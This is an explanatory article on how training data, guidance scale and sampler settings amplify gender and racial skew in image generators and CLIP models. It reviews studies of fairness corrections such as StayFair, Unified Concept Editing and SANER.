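Two kinds of skew in a dataset could make a model biased. The first is unequal representation. If a dataset has 80 men and 20 women, and 10% of each look angry, women are underrepresented but anger is not correlated with gender. The second is a correlation between gender and another trait. If a dataset has 50 men and 50 women, but nine of the ten angry faces are male, a model can learn to associate anger with men.

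In a 2025 study of expression classifiers, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that uneven representation mattered less than skewed associations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested data balancing on CLIP-type models in *CLIP the Bias* (2024). Further training on balanced data corrected uneven representation well but was less effective against skewed associations. Balancing tended to improve the models' ability to classify pictures, but it could make them worse at finding the right picture for a text.

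Neither study tested an image generator, where the number of pictures of men and women probably matters more. A generator determines the gender of the person shown whenever the prompt doesn't specify it, while an expression classifier only labels existing faces. Still, if the results carry over to generators, adding more pictures of women to LAION-5B would do little to weaken its association between men and anger unless some of those women looked angry.

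### Why guidance sharpens a skew

Data is not the only possible source of a skewed picture. The guidance scale w, which controls how strongly the prompt steers a picture, also matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, describe what guidance aims for as

p_w(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)^w,

where x is a picture and y the prompt. The first factor, p(x), is how likely the model is to draw the picture without a prompt, and the second, p(y | x), is how well the picture fits the prompt. At w = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary answer to the prompt. A higher w favours pictures that fit the prompt especially well.

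To see what this does to gender, suppose that how well a picture fits "engineer" depends only on whether it shows a man or a woman. Then

(men : women at scale w) = (men : women without a prompt) × r^w,

where r is the ratio of men to women with the prompt at w = 1, divided by the ratio without a prompt. If the model draws equal numbers without a prompt and 60% men for "engineer", r is 1.5. At the common setting of 7.5, the ratio becomes 1.5^7.5 ≈ 21, so 95% of the engineers are men. In reality the shift is much smaller, because the fit depends on many other things, such as helmets and machines, and the software only approximates the formula.

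Under this formula, guidance can also turn a majority into a minority, because it pushes the output away from whatever the model draws without a prompt. Suppose 61% of the people the model draws without a prompt are women, and a prompt for some job gives 55% women at w = 1. The same calculation as before gives 43% women at w = 3.

Something similar seems to happen in newer generators. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, each with four prompt wordings. They used US labour statistics to identify the majority gender in each job.

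| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for mostly male jobs where guidance added men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Average increase in those cases | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Prompts for mostly female jobs where guidance added women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average increase in those cases | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

The balance point, at which guidance changed nothing, was 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. The team took this as a sign that both models tend to generate more women than men when they have no prompt. To test this, they replaced the empty prompt with one shifted towards "male". The balance point moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female jobs shrank. Since they changed nothing else, this is fairly direct evidence that the empty prompt affects both.

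Guidance could explain part of the general skew towards men that Luccioni and colleagues found in early Stable Diffusion. However, neither of these two newer models is known to have been trained on LAION, and this test was not run on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Guidance could also explain the few points of amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues corrected for differences between captions and prompts.

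### Changing the sampler and leaving the model alone

*How I Met Your Bias* tests more of the settings that control how a trained model makes pictures. Most of its experiments use small models and data with a known skew. In one dataset of handwritten digits, 90% of the images of each digit have the same background colour, such as red for zero. In a set of portraits, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men.

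A generator trained on such data should reproduce the skew, but it did so only at some settings. At low guidance scales, and with fewer steps, the pictures were less skewed than the training data. At high scales they were more skewed. Because the skew of the training digits is known exactly, this comparison avoids the problem of finding the right captions in LAION-5B. (For the portraits the baseline is less clear, because the paper gives the skew as 95% in the text and 99.5% in a figure caption.)

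The researchers varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. A score of image quality stopped improving early, while the share of men kept rising. Using fewer steps might produce slightly more women with little loss of quality.

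The exact numbers are open to doubt. A vision-language model labelled gender by answering whether the person was male, and it may make more mistakes on pictures made in very few steps, which tend to be rougher. If it failed to label an extra 4% of the men in those pictures as male, that error alone would produce the whole effect. The researchers reduced this risk by keeping only pictures with one clearly visible face. Without a baseline for LAION-5B, the result also cannot show whether any of these settings amplifies the skew in the data.

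The researchers think that using a small number of steps causes numerical errors early on, which send some pictures away from the typical result. They had expected extra random noise during generation to have a similar effect, but it made the digits more skewed, and only when it was added while the background colour was being decided. They think this happened because most paths lead to a typical picture, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths.

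Rahman and colleagues examined guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using one prompt each for a lawyer, a librarian and a scientist. Generating pictures at every setting is slow, so they trained a small model to predict how the apparent gender develops during denoising, which takes 0.26 seconds per sample instead of 5. The table shows the plausible range for the largest gap from an even gender split across the tested guidance scales.

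| Prompt | Standard version 1.5 | With Kim and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 37 to 47 points | 16 to 26 points |
| Librarian | 41 to 51 points | 34 to 44 points |
| Scientist | 7 to 17 points | 4 to 14 points |

The lawyers looked male and the librarians female at every scale, so a user could not avoid the skew by changing the scale. With a tolerance of 10 points, both occupations fail the test, with or without the correction, and the result for scientists is inconclusive.

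The ranges cover chance variation but not errors in the small model's predictions. In 18 of 24 checks, those predictions differed from real Stable Diffusion output by no more than chance would explain. For the scientist at a scale of 20, they were off by 9 points on average, almost as much as the tolerance. An error of that size would not change the results for librarians or for the standard model's lawyers, but it could make the result for lawyers with the correction inconclusive and change the result for scientists in either direction.

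### Making a finished model fairer

Developers can also train a finished generator towards a chosen mix of people. In 2024, Shen and colleagues published a method that fine-tunes the model on its own output, with a penalty when the mix of people in a batch departs from a target such as half women. Another method, Unified Concept Editing, directly changes the layers that connect the prompt's words to the picture.

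Kim and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 occupations and found that the gains depend on the guidance scale. They split the total bias into two parts:

total bias = (share at scale w − share at the reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share).

If the target is 50% women and a model draws 45% at the reference scale of 7.5 but 35% at 12.5, it is 15 points below the target at 12.5. The change in scale accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 5 were already missing at 7.5. Fairness training mainly reduces the shortfall at the reference scale, because developers train and test at one scale. After fine-tuning at 7.5, the share of women still varied by an average of 19.3 points as the scale went from 2.5 to 12.5. With Unified Concept Editing, it varied by 13.2 points.

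Training for several scales did not solve this. When the team applied Unified Concept Editing with randomly chosen scales, the variation was 13.7 points, and when they made a separate model for each scale, it rose to 30.6. The random-scale version was still fairer than the original model. At the worst scale for each occupation, it averaged 24.2 points from an even split, compared with 32.5 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5.

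Measured quality fell only slightly. The score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 27.61 for the original model to 27.54 with fine-tuning and 27.28 with Unified Concept Editing. Automatic scores for beauty and human preference hardly changed, although such scores have their own biases.

The team's own method, StayFair, corrects the guidance without changing the trained model. For each prompt, it searches for a shift of the empty prompt that gives the same share of women at the lowest and highest guidance scales. When added to the two repaired models, it reduced their variation to 9.4 and 7.6 points. It also reduced racial variation in Stable Diffusion 3 from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

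StayFair keeps a model's mix of people steady but does not make it fair. With StayFair, FLUX.2 was still 36 points from an even split at the worst scale, so about 86% of the people shown in a typical job had the same gender. The search also takes time for every new prompt. A faster version needs ten test pictures but achieved a little over half of the full search's reduction in variation.

Correcting one bias in a CLIP model can also worsen another. *Data Matters Most* tests Bias Prompts, a method that removes the direction associated with gender or race from text vectors. On the larger model trained on LAION-400M, the method cut the gender skew in crime labels from 2.18 to 0.12. But the racial skew rose from 2.76 to 4.31, and the share of all portraits with a crime label rose from 3% to 9%.

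A second method, SANER, had the opposite effect on the same model, reducing racial skew to 1.85 but raising gender skew to 2.84. *SANER* (2024) had reported that the method reduced gender bias, and did so more when trained on more captions. Those tests used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different dataset, so the method may need new tests before anyone relies on it for a model trained on LAION.
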